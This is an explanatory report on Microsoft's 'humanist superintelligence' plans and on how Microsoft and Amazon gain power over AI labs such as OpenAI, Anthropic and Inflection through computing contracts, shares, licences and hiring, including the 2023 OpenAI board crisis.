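# Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" and the power of cloud companies over AI

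## The companies, the people and the documents

Microsoft AI, the division of Microsoft that trains the company's own models, calls the very capable AI it wants to build "humanist superintelligence". This AI would have limited autonomy, usually specialize in one field such as medicine, and stay subordinate to people. The division's head, Mustafa Suleyman, set out the idea in an essay in November 2025. "Superintelligence" alone means AI that performs far beyond humans, either at all tasks or, in a narrower use, within one field.

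Microsoft is also a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale. The other main ones are Amazon and Google. Microsoft and Amazon each own stakes in leading AI labs, supply them with computing and sell their models. Both have also published rules for managing the dangers of their own most capable models. Those rules, like Suleyman's promises, are about keeping AI systems under control. The stakes and contracts give the two companies themselves power over AI, and it isn't obvious that the promises limit it.

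### What a cloud company sells and what a lab needs

A hyperscaler builds data centres, fills them with servers and rents the servers out. A bank that runs its payment system on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, or on Amazon Web Services (AWS) pays for the machines by the hour or the second instead of buying its own. Hyperscalers also sell databases, security tools and, increasingly, AI models. To use a model, the customer's software sends a request over the internet. The model runs on the hyperscaler's chips, and the customer pays according to how much text goes in and comes out.

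Microsoft's catalogue of models is Microsoft Foundry, and Amazon's is Amazon Bedrock. The catalogues contain first-party models, which the hyperscaler developed itself, and hosted models, which come from another company. A company's rules for its own models do not necessarily cover the models it hosts, though the two can look much alike to the buyer. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, a fact sheet for one of Microsoft's models, promises customers a single licence, a single bill and easy switching between models, as long as they stay inside Foundry.

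An AI lab is a company that trains frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model is essentially a file of billions of numbers, called parameters, which are roughly random when training starts. The lab's computers feed the model a stretch of text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Further rounds of training then reward the model for useful answers and completed tasks. All this arithmetic has to run for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, with links between them fast enough that they work as one machine.

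Serving, which means running the finished model for its users, also requires chips for every answer. An agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) uses far more of them than a chatbot that replies once. The cost therefore grows with the number of users and with what they ask for.

Microsoft AI trained MAI-1-preview, one of its early and fairly modest language models, announced in August 2025, on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *MAI (Microsoft)*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru. An H100 cost about $25,000 to $40,000, so the chips alone come to roughly half a billion dollars, not counting buildings, cooling or electricity.

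Few companies can spend like that on one model while also building for the next. Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on equipment in its last fiscal year, according to *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in February 2026 to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year. AI is the main reason both numbers are so large, though Microsoft's covers the whole company and Amazon's includes warehouses and delivery.

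A lab can raise money and rent computing power, but it mostly can't build data centres at this scale by itself in time, because they need land, power connections and chips that other companies also want. Other cloud companies, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, also rent to labs, so a lab can choose among a few providers.

### The two hyperscalers and their partners

A partnership between a hyperscaler and a lab is a lasting set of contracts that covers some mix of investment, computing, licences and sales. Microsoft has partnered with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019, and Amazon has partnered with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, since 2023. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

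For years Microsoft relied almost completely on OpenAI. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that the company's AI work built on its "most strategic and important partnership with OpenAI", and that it would keep building infrastructure, including its own chips, to suit OpenAI's plans. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant, which is built into Word, Excel and other products.

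Microsoft's and Amazon's ties to AI developers have become less exclusive. By mid-2025 customers were telling Microsoft that Copilot had too many bugs and automated tasks in Excel and PowerPoint poorly. Charles Lamanna, an executive, proposed that Microsoft also pay Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," he said later. Parekh (2026) quotes the remark in *AI*, a newsletter post, from reporting by The Information. Copilot now sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft itself. OpenAI, in turn, has had a contract for computing from Amazon's AWS since November 2025.

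Microsoft's first-party models carry the prefix MAI. They are newer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's and so far less advanced. Microsoft announced seven of them at Build, its developer conference, in 2026. One was MAI-Thinking-1, which Suleyman described as the company's "first reasoning model", meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. According to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Targets Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model*, he told the audience that independent early testers preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. That's a respectable result, but Microsoft was comparing its best reasoning model with a mid-sized model from Anthropic, one of its partners. *Discover and build with the latest MAI models*, from Microsoft AI, also lists models for speech, images and code.

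Microsoft still needs its partners, but it also competes with them. *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft's AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft fell behind after an early lead, that its investors worry about its reliance on OpenAI, and that its staff are working hard to beat OpenAI and Anthropic.

Amazon calls its own models Nova. It launched them in December 2024, sells them alongside Claude through Bedrock, and has pitched them largely on price and speed. Amazon and Microsoft both have their own models, but their partners' models are better known.

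### Mustafa Suleyman

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, according to a 2024 Jersey Evening Post article. He later worked at Google, left in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, a start-up with its own models and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Nadella announced that Suleyman was joining Microsoft to run Microsoft AI, a new organisation responsible for Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser.

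Suleyman's job has since narrowed. GeekWire reported that Microsoft formed a Superintelligence team under him in November 2025. On 17 March 2026, Nadella handed Copilot to another executive, Jacob Andreou, so that Suleyman could give his time to models. Nadella and Suleyman explained the change to staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Suleyman wrote that his "overriding mission" at Microsoft was to create superintelligence that does good for millions of people. Both men also wrote about the cost of goods sold, here meaning what Microsoft pays to provide AI to its customers. Good models of its own would lower that cost, so the superintelligence effort has an ordinary business purpose as well as a humanist one.

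Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI at the start of December 2026. He had just told an interviewer that AI companies should stop developing models they cannot reliably control, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its frontier models for severe dangers and deciding whether to release them. Most developers pick a few dangers, typically help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI that takes over the work of AI research. For each danger, the framework sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. A threshold might be that the model can guide a person with ordinary biology training through every step of producing a known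 pathogen.

The developer then tests its models against the threshold, before release and often during training. If a model reaches it, the developer has to add protections, such as tighter security around the parameters or filters on what the model will answer, and can release the model only if it finds that these reduce the danger enough.

Anthropic published the first well-known document of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The practice spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that the South Korean and British governments hosted. The signatories included Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, which Suleyman had left two months earlier. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all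 if no safeguard could keep its risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which is why Microsoft's framework and Amazon's both date from that month.

The Seoul commitments are voluntary. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, with outside help where it thinks that appropriate. The commitments cover the risks that a model or system poses. They do not address who owns the model, who supplies its computing, or how many other companies depend on that supplier.

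### Power concentration, and three forms of power

Power concentration is the gathering of economic, political or coercive power in so few hands that others can no longer check it. A very large company doesn't meet this definition if its customers can leave, its rivals can catch up and its government can regulate it. Microsoft's critics worry about losing these checks, and its chief executive has voiced a similar concern. *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Nadella warned in June 2026 against a future in which a handful of technology giants, which could include Microsoft, control AI.

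Hyperscalers can hold power of at least three forms, and arguments about them often slide from one to another.

Market power is the ability to shape prices, terms and who gets to compete. A start-up that sells an AI assistant for office work has to find customers one at a time, whereas Microsoft can put Copilot in front of the 450 million customers who already use Microsoft 365, its suite of office software. This reach is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee sales. According to Herrera's figures, only about 4.5% of those customers, some 20 million, were paying for Copilot features in mid-2026.

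Power over a lab is the ability to steer what a particular lab does or decide whether it can carry on. A hyperscaler may get this power from owning shares in the lab, supplying its computing, or being able to outbid it for its own staff. Inflection is the clearest example. When Suleyman moved to Microsoft, his co-founder Karén Simonyan went too. Nadella wrote that "several members" of the team had chosen to join them, while Bass (2024), in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder*, reported that most of the staff had. They went voluntarily, but Microsoft's hiring left a lab that had been training its own models without most of its staff. Because Inflection was a small competitor, this had an enormous effect on the lab but only a slight one on the market, which is a good reason to distinguish power over a lab from power over the market.

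Power over society through AI is the ability to influence how people work, what they learn and how institutions treat them by controlling AI systems they depend on. England's National Health Service recently rolled out Copilot to more than 500,000 staff, according to Herrera. Microsoft's decisions about which model answers, what it refuses and what it costs now affect the daily work of those staff. The health service can limit Microsoft's power by cancelling the contract. Microsoft's decisions would matter much more if AI did most of the work, the staff who once did it had gone, and no other supplier could step in. A company might reach that position without breaking any competition law or having a model that crosses a capability threshold.

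### The texts

Suleyman, Microsoft and Amazon have made their case and their promises in six main texts:

- September 2023: *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman's book with the writer Michael Bhaskar, on whether societies can contain powerful new technologies.
- February 2025: Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its safety framework under the Seoul commitments.
- February 2025: Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, the counterpart at Amazon.
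- November 2025: *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman's essay for Microsoft AI.
- February 2026: Microsoft's revised version of its *Frontier Governance Framework*.
- September 2026: the draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, 37 pages long by the count of Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Microsoft published it on 14 September for six weeks of public comment. It applies to the in-house MAI models, and Microsoft intends the final version to guide their development from 2027, according to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*.

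## How a cloud company gains power over an AI lab

Microsoft's and Amazon's power over a lab comes from controlling things it needs, such as chips and access to customers, and from rights they would keep after a dispute, such as a licence to its models. How much power each of these gives depends on how easily the lab could do without it. None of the published terms lets either company tell a lab what to build.

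Much more is public about Anthropic than about OpenAI, because Anthropic had to describe its main contracts to investors before it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. The first public version of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), came out on 26 October with 33 exhibits, some of them contracts with suppliers. Anthropic blacked out prices and many of the targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). OpenAI has made no such filing, so information about its terms comes from announcements, press reports and Microsoft's accounts.

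### The four partnerships in late 2026

Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). The two companies rewrote their contract on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a stated public purpose. They amended the contract again on 27 April 2026, the latest change they have announced. Under the current terms, as Microsoft (2026) summarised them, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud and pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, and Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

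Amazon's tie to OpenAI is newer than its tie to Anthropic. The news site index.vn reports that in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS.

In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The Azure commitment has since grown by half. When Anthropic went public, Microsoft also joined a $26 billion sale of non-voting shares to chip and cloud suppliers. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, which left $6 billion for Microsoft and four other companies.

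The table's figures for Anthropic come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The table gives Microsoft's stake in OpenAI as OpenAI (2025) announced it. Later funding rounds have probably diluted that stake.

| Partnership | Investment | Stake | Computing the lab has agreed to buy | Use and sale of models |
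|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | Over $13 billion | About 27% (October 2025) | $250 billion of Azure, on top of earlier contracts | Licence through 2032; new products normally come to Azure first |
| Amazon–Anthropic | About $18 billion | 14.6% without votes, plus convertible notes | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock for a fee |
| Amazon–OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | Not public | $138 billion | Amazon is the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's business platform |
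| Microsoft–Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, plus a part of the $26 billion share sale | Not public | At least $44.9 billion, through May 2033 | Microsoft sells Claude through its cloud for a fee and uses it in Copilot |

### Computing

Anthropic has to pay Amazon and Microsoft for a minimum amount of computing, even if it uses less. According to Zinner, it can end either contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. It can also drop parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft never delivers the capacity. A supplier that stopped delivering would therefore risk losing tens of billions of dollars in guaranteed payments.

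A supplier still has considerable freedom to favour itself. Microsoft has to decide whether a new hall of servers goes to Copilot, OpenAI or Anthropic. If a lab plans to start training a model in March and the chips arrive in June, its rivals gain three months. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic added that suppliers might also put other customers first, including competitors in which they have invested. That warning applies to Microsoft and Amazon, which have both invested in OpenAI.

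A supplier can also gain power over a lab by designing its own chips, because the lab finds it harder to leave as it optimises more of its software for them. For example, engineers who have spent a year tuning a model's software for Amazon's Trainium chips would have to redo part of that work to move it to Nvidia's.

Anthropic has worked hard to avoid this kind of dependence. It spent years building what it calls an orchestration layer, software that assigns each job to whichever Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD chips suit it. It has also contracted for up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. From early 2027 either side can cancel those contracts on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can leave easily but could also lose the capacity at short notice.

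Anthropic has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings while Anthropic leases the equipment. The leases cost $125.2 billion over five years. Independence from the cloud companies is expensive, and it leaves Anthropic owing money to other companies. Broadcom, the chip company, will cover up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent in exchange for notes at 9% interest, with the interest added to the debt every quarter. At that rate, each $1 billion would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

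OpenAI had less choice for most of its history. Microsoft was its only cloud supplier until January 2025, and then held a right of first refusal. If Oracle offered OpenAI a data centre, OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to take the business instead. The right also gave other suppliers little reason to prepare a good offer, since Microsoft could take the business at the last minute.

Microsoft gave up the right in October 2025, in the same agreement that brought it the $250 billion of Azure orders. OpenAI has since spread its orders widely. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI computing contracts, at face value. Microsoft's $250 billion is about a third of that, and Oracle now has a larger share, about $300 billion.

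### Shares, votes and conditional money

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, which would normally give it a good deal of influence over the board, but it holds Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. They become ordinary voting shares only when Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the majority of the board.

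Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares at a low price agreed years ago. Exchanging all of them would lift its stake to 23.6%, according to Lichtenberg, and still wouldn't give it a vote. A clause stops Amazon from converting notes once its stake would pass 12%. Amazon can waive this limit and chose not to. (Since it already owns 14.6%, the limit presumably counts the shares on some other basis.)

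Amazon may have more influence over Anthropic through money it hasn't yet provided than through the shares it already owns. Under an April 2026 agreement, Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion. Anthropic unlocks each step by reaching a milestone for computing capacity in its commercial contracts with Amazon. If Anthropic moved a large amount of work to another cloud and took Amazon's capacity more slowly, it would presumably wait longer for the money. Anthropic blacked out the exact milestones.

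Amazon's $15 billion would be useful to Anthropic but not essential, because Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For a lab short of cash, the same money would be a strong reason to stay close to Amazon.

If Amazon never converts the notes into stock, it can recover the loan by withholding money it owes Anthropic under other contracts. At the flotation price of $83 a share, the notes are worth far more as stock, because they convert at about $2 or $5 a share. The right to withhold money would start to matter if Anthropic's shares lost about 95% of their value, and a lab in that position would badly need the withheld cash.

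Microsoft's shares in OpenAI have given it power mainly through the ability to withhold consent. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to become a public benefit corporation in 2025, since Microsoft held rights under the old structure and could have blocked or delayed the change. Microsoft agreed as part of a deal that gave it the 27% stake, the Azure orders and a longer licence, and it gave up the right of first refusal, among other things. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the new company's board, so Microsoft can't choose the people who run OpenAI. Microsoft still gained a lot by agreeing, but it can't use this power again, because OpenAI has now restructured and doesn't need its permission for another restructuring.

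### Revenue shares, marketplaces and exclusivity

Many of Anthropic's customers buy Claude through a cloud company's marketplace rather than from Anthropic's website. A company that already runs its systems on AWS can add Claude to its existing bill, which is easier than getting its purchasing department to approve a new supplier. The cloud company keeps a fee. Between January and September 2026, the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 44% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% three years earlier, according to Lichtenberg.

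A hyperscaler could use this position to ask for a higher fee when the contract comes up for renewal, or to steer customers towards its own models by price or placement. It can also learn what customers pay for Claude, which Anthropic lists as a risk in its filing. But Claude is available in all three big marketplaces, so a customer who prefers it to Amazon's Nova can get it elsewhere. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also signs its own contracts with marketplace customers. Anthropic therefore knows who they are and could go on selling to them directly.

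Anthropic's reliance on marketplaces may have peaked, though the evidence is only one quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives their share of revenue as 48% for the first half of 2026. Combined with the nine-month figure and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, this implies the share fell to about 40% in the third quarter.

Under a revenue-sharing agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Neither company's announcement gives the percentage or the cap. The payments leave OpenAI with less money to build alternatives to Microsoft, but they don't let Microsoft make decisions for OpenAI.

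Microsoft gained much more from its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Until April 2026, a business that wanted to build those models into its own software through a cloud provider had to use Azure, and after moving one project there, it would often move others. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in a memo that month that the partnership limited OpenAI's reach among businesses. Microsoft then gave up its exclusive right and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling the models, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes.

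OpenAI's new products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. But OpenAI has also made Amazon the only outside cloud company that can distribute Frontier. Amazon won that exclusive right by offering OpenAI up to $50 billion when Microsoft's exclusivity was about to end, so a lab may escape one cloud company's exclusive terms by accepting another's.

### The licence

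Microsoft's licence is probably its strongest protection against OpenAI, and Amazon has announced nothing comparable with Anthropic. An ordinary cloud customer never holds the model, but the October 2025 agreement gives Microsoft rights to the weights (the parameters that make up a trained model), the architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning it. A company with all of these can run the model on its own chips and adapt it to its own products, even if the lab that made it stops cooperating.

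Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI can't shut down Copilot by withdrawing them, at least until the licence ends in 2032. Microsoft could also use those models to improve its own, within any limits the contract sets. The licence stopped being exclusive in April 2026, so OpenAI can now license the same technology to Amazon or anyone else, but Microsoft kept its own access.

But a licence to finished models loses value quickly. If OpenAI lost its researchers, Microsoft would be left with a model that competitors would overtake within months. The October 2025 agreement therefore also covered "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, including models meant only for internal use. Microsoft kept its rights to these until 2030, or until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first.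 OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system that could do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as a person. The April 2026 announcement mentions only models and products, so it isn't clear whether Microsoft can still see the research.

Before October 2025, OpenAI's strongest leverage over Microsoft was its sole power to decide when it had built AGI, a decision that could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, which is understandable, since the standard was vague and OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake. The October agreement gave the decision to the expert panel. The April amendment made OpenAI's revenue payments "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reads this as the end of the AGI condition on those payments. The change gave Microsoft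 certainty about the payments and removed a way for OpenAI to end them.

### Sight of a lab's plans

When a lab orders computing, it reveals something about its strategy to the supplier. If it asks for 100,000 chips in a single building by next autumn, the supplier knows roughly when the next big training run will start and how much larger it will be than the last one. If the lab asks for many smaller clusters near big cities, it probably expects a surge of users. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers may gain insight into its operations and computing needs that "could inform their competitive strategies".

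Microsoft trains MAI models and Amazon trains Nova, so both have a use for such knowledge. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of it reaches the people who train the models. Commercial contracts usually include confidentiality terms, and a cloud company that passed one customer's secrets to its own product team would frighten its other customers. But the same executives often oversee both the cloud and AI businesses, and they can't forget what they know about a rival's timetable when they plan their own.

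### The clause that held Microsoft back

A large cloud company that can build its own frontier model has a much stronger bargaining position with an AI lab, because it can refuse a deal. For years Microsoft gave up part of this option, since its earlier contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman discussed both restrictions publicly in November 2025, after they had ended.

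The cap counted arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a language model at about

6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of words that the model reads during training. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster the size of the one behind MAI-1-preview, with each of its 15,000 chips managing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish this imaginary model in about a million seconds, or 12 days. Doubling both the parameters and the text would quadruple the operations and take the cluster about 46 days. The actual number in the contract isn't public, but any fixed cap would become tighter every year, because the leading labs kept training larger models on more text.

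Microsoft signed the clause because it already had access to everything OpenAI built, and a second large research programme would have cost billions of dollars to produce much the same thing. OpenAI would have been reckless to hand over its models and some of its methods to a far richer company without some protection. The clause made Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI, whereas people usually worry that these deals will make the lab dependent on the cloud company. It also explains why Suleyman, one of the best-known figures in AI, spent his first 18 months at Microsoft running a lab that wasn't allowed to build a frontier model.

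Microsoft could pursue "humanist superintelligence" only after its contract with OpenAI changed. The October 2025 agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and less than two weeks later Suleyman announced his Superintelligence team. The agreement kept one earlier restriction in a narrower form. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before the expert panel had verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft's models would have to stay below certain computing thresholds. OpenAI described those thresholds as much larger than the systems behind the leading models of the time. The April 2026 announcement doesn't mention them. There is no announced limit on models that Microsoft builds without OpenAI's technology.

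### Money that comes back

When a large cloud company invests in an AI lab and the lab spends the money on that company's computing, critics call it circular spending. Amazon's April 2026 agreement with Anthropic is a good example.

Suppose Anthropic reaches one of its milestones and Amazon pays it $5 billion for new shares. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year, so Amazon would get its $5 billion back in about five and a half months and still own the shares. Amazon would record the $5 billion it paid as an investment, which doesn't reduce its profit, and the $5 billion it received as AWS revenue.

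If providing the computing costs Amazon $3.5 billion in chips, buildings and electricity (an invented figure, since Amazon doesn't publish the real one), it has in effect bought $5 billion of shares for $3.5 billion. If investors then see Anthropic growing and value it more highly, the Anthropic shares Amazon already owns rise in value too. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on private investments, most of them from Anthropic.

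When a lab spends a hyperscaler's investment on that hyperscaler's cloud services, the returning money can be mistaken for demand. Investors see AWS growing and conclude that demand for AI is rising, and Amazon builds more data centres. If the lab then fails, Amazon loses the value of its shares in the lab and a very big customer at the same time, and is left with the extra data centres.

How serious this is depends on how much of the lab's spending the hyperscaler funds. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add $15 billion. Even if Anthropic spent all $33 billion on AWS, it would cover only 30% of the minimum commitment, and at least $77 billion would have to come from elsewhere. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors were paying much of the bill. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue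 of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, so customers were paying for the computing. The charge of circularity was then much weaker for Anthropic, at least for as long as the customers stay.

Microsoft has by now earned back its $13 billion investment in OpenAI several times over. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026 alone, it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year. OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, so it's hard to tell how much of this money originally came from customers and how much from OpenAI's other investors, who now include Amazon.

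### OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and its only cloud supplier, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only minutes before everyone else.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Late on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, and Microsoft indicated that their colleagues would be welcome too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. By Tuesday night, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

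Microsoft's formal rights had been useless on the Friday, but by Monday it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs, the chips to continue their work and a legal right to the models they had already built. In an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher that week, Nadella described Microsoft's position as "below them, above them, around them". Microsoft also still held much of the money it had committed to OpenAI. Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that a large part of the investment was Azure credit rather than cash.

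Microsoft was only partly responsible for reversing the decision. It gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go, which made their threat to leave believable, but they had their own reasons to want Altman back and might well have revolted anyway. Many were loyal to him, and many were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would probably have collapsed without him. Microsoft didn't choose the new directors, and it would have struggled to rebuild OpenAI internally while its customers waited. Nadella said repeatedly that he was happy to work with Altman at either company.

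Microsoft then got a non-voting observer seat on the new board, which would at least have kept the board's decisions from surprising it again. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were looking into the partnership.

The same threat would be much weaker today. OpenAI has contracts with Oracle and Amazon as well as Microsoft, its staff own shares worth far more than in 2023, and Microsoft is now one of several very large investors. The licence is the only part of Microsoft's position that week that remains largely intact.

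### Inflection, March 2024

Four months later Microsoft used similar means on a much smaller lab, Inflection AI, which had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors that included Microsoft and Nvidia. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, sat on Microsoft's board. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff of about 70.

Microsoft licensed Inflection's models instead of buying the company. Press reports at the time put the total payment at about $650 million, of which about $620 million was for the non-exclusive licence and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to repay its investors, found a new chief executive and turned to selling AI tools to businesses.

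Microsoft got the people and the right to use what they had made, which is most of what a buyer of an AI lab wants. It did not take on the company's name, chatbot or obligations. Competition authorities had to decide whether such a deal counts as a merger.

It is debatable whether this deal was an exercise of power. Inflection agreed to the terms, and its investors got their money back. Its chatbot, Pi, was free, and Inflection had no obvious way to pay for the larger models it needed to stay competitive. Microsoft hadn't caused this problem, and without the deal Inflection might have shrunk slowly and returned nothing to anyone. But a lab in that position can't easily refuse such an offer, and only a handful of companies can make one. The case also shows that a lab is fragile when its value lies almost entirely in a few dozen people who can resign.

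Nobody could do this to Anthropic or OpenAI now. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public, and its leading staff already own enough of it to be very hard to tempt away. The method still works on small labs that might otherwise have grown into competitors, so it could affect the market for longer than it affects any one lab.

### Which side depends on the other

The large cloud companies also have a lot to lose. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of the company's total and more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from Windows licences and Surface devices. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis in which OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft has filled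 data centres with equipment for OpenAI, and it would take years to find other customers who could use that much.

Microsoft and OpenAI now need each other to about the same degree. A complete break would probably hurt OpenAI more, because it would lose about a third of its contracted computing while chips are scarce, and Microsoft would keep its licence. But a break would also wreck Microsoft's growth and much of the value of its stake, so Microsoft can't credibly threaten one over an ordinary disagreement. Since October 2025, OpenAI has won the freedom to use any cloud for its computing and its sales, which it probably couldn't have done if Microsoft controlled it. Microsoft also gained from those negotiations, winning the freedom to compete with OpenAI.

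Amazon and Anthropic are less evenly matched. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's yearly minimum payments at about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, which Amazon could lose without much trouble. If they split, Anthropic would lose about a sixth of its contracted computing and one of its three cloud marketplaces. But Amazon's investment in Anthropic gives it a reason for restraint. It valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years. Withholding chips from Anthropic to help Nova would cost Amazon far more in the value of that holding than it would earn from extra Nova subscriptions.

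Microsoft's partnership with Anthropic is the weakest of the established ones. Anthropic's payments are about 2.1% of Microsoft's revenue, and Azure provides only about 7% of Anthropic's contracted computing. Either company could replace the other, although Copilot would be worse for a while without Claude. Amazon's partnership with OpenAI is too new to judge with much confidence. AWS has just under a fifth of OpenAI's computing contracts, which helps OpenAI mainly as a counterweight to Microsoft.

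All of this assumes that demand for AI keeps growing. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes fixed sums for years, while many of its customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. If sales fell sharply, Anthropic would have to ask its suppliers for more time or lower minimums. Amazon could then ask for something in return, perhaps better terms in Bedrock, a licence like Microsoft's or a say in Anthropic's plans. An existing contract gives a supplier the most power when the lab is in trouble, and the terms that look harmless in 2026 have not yet been tested by a sharp fall in sales.

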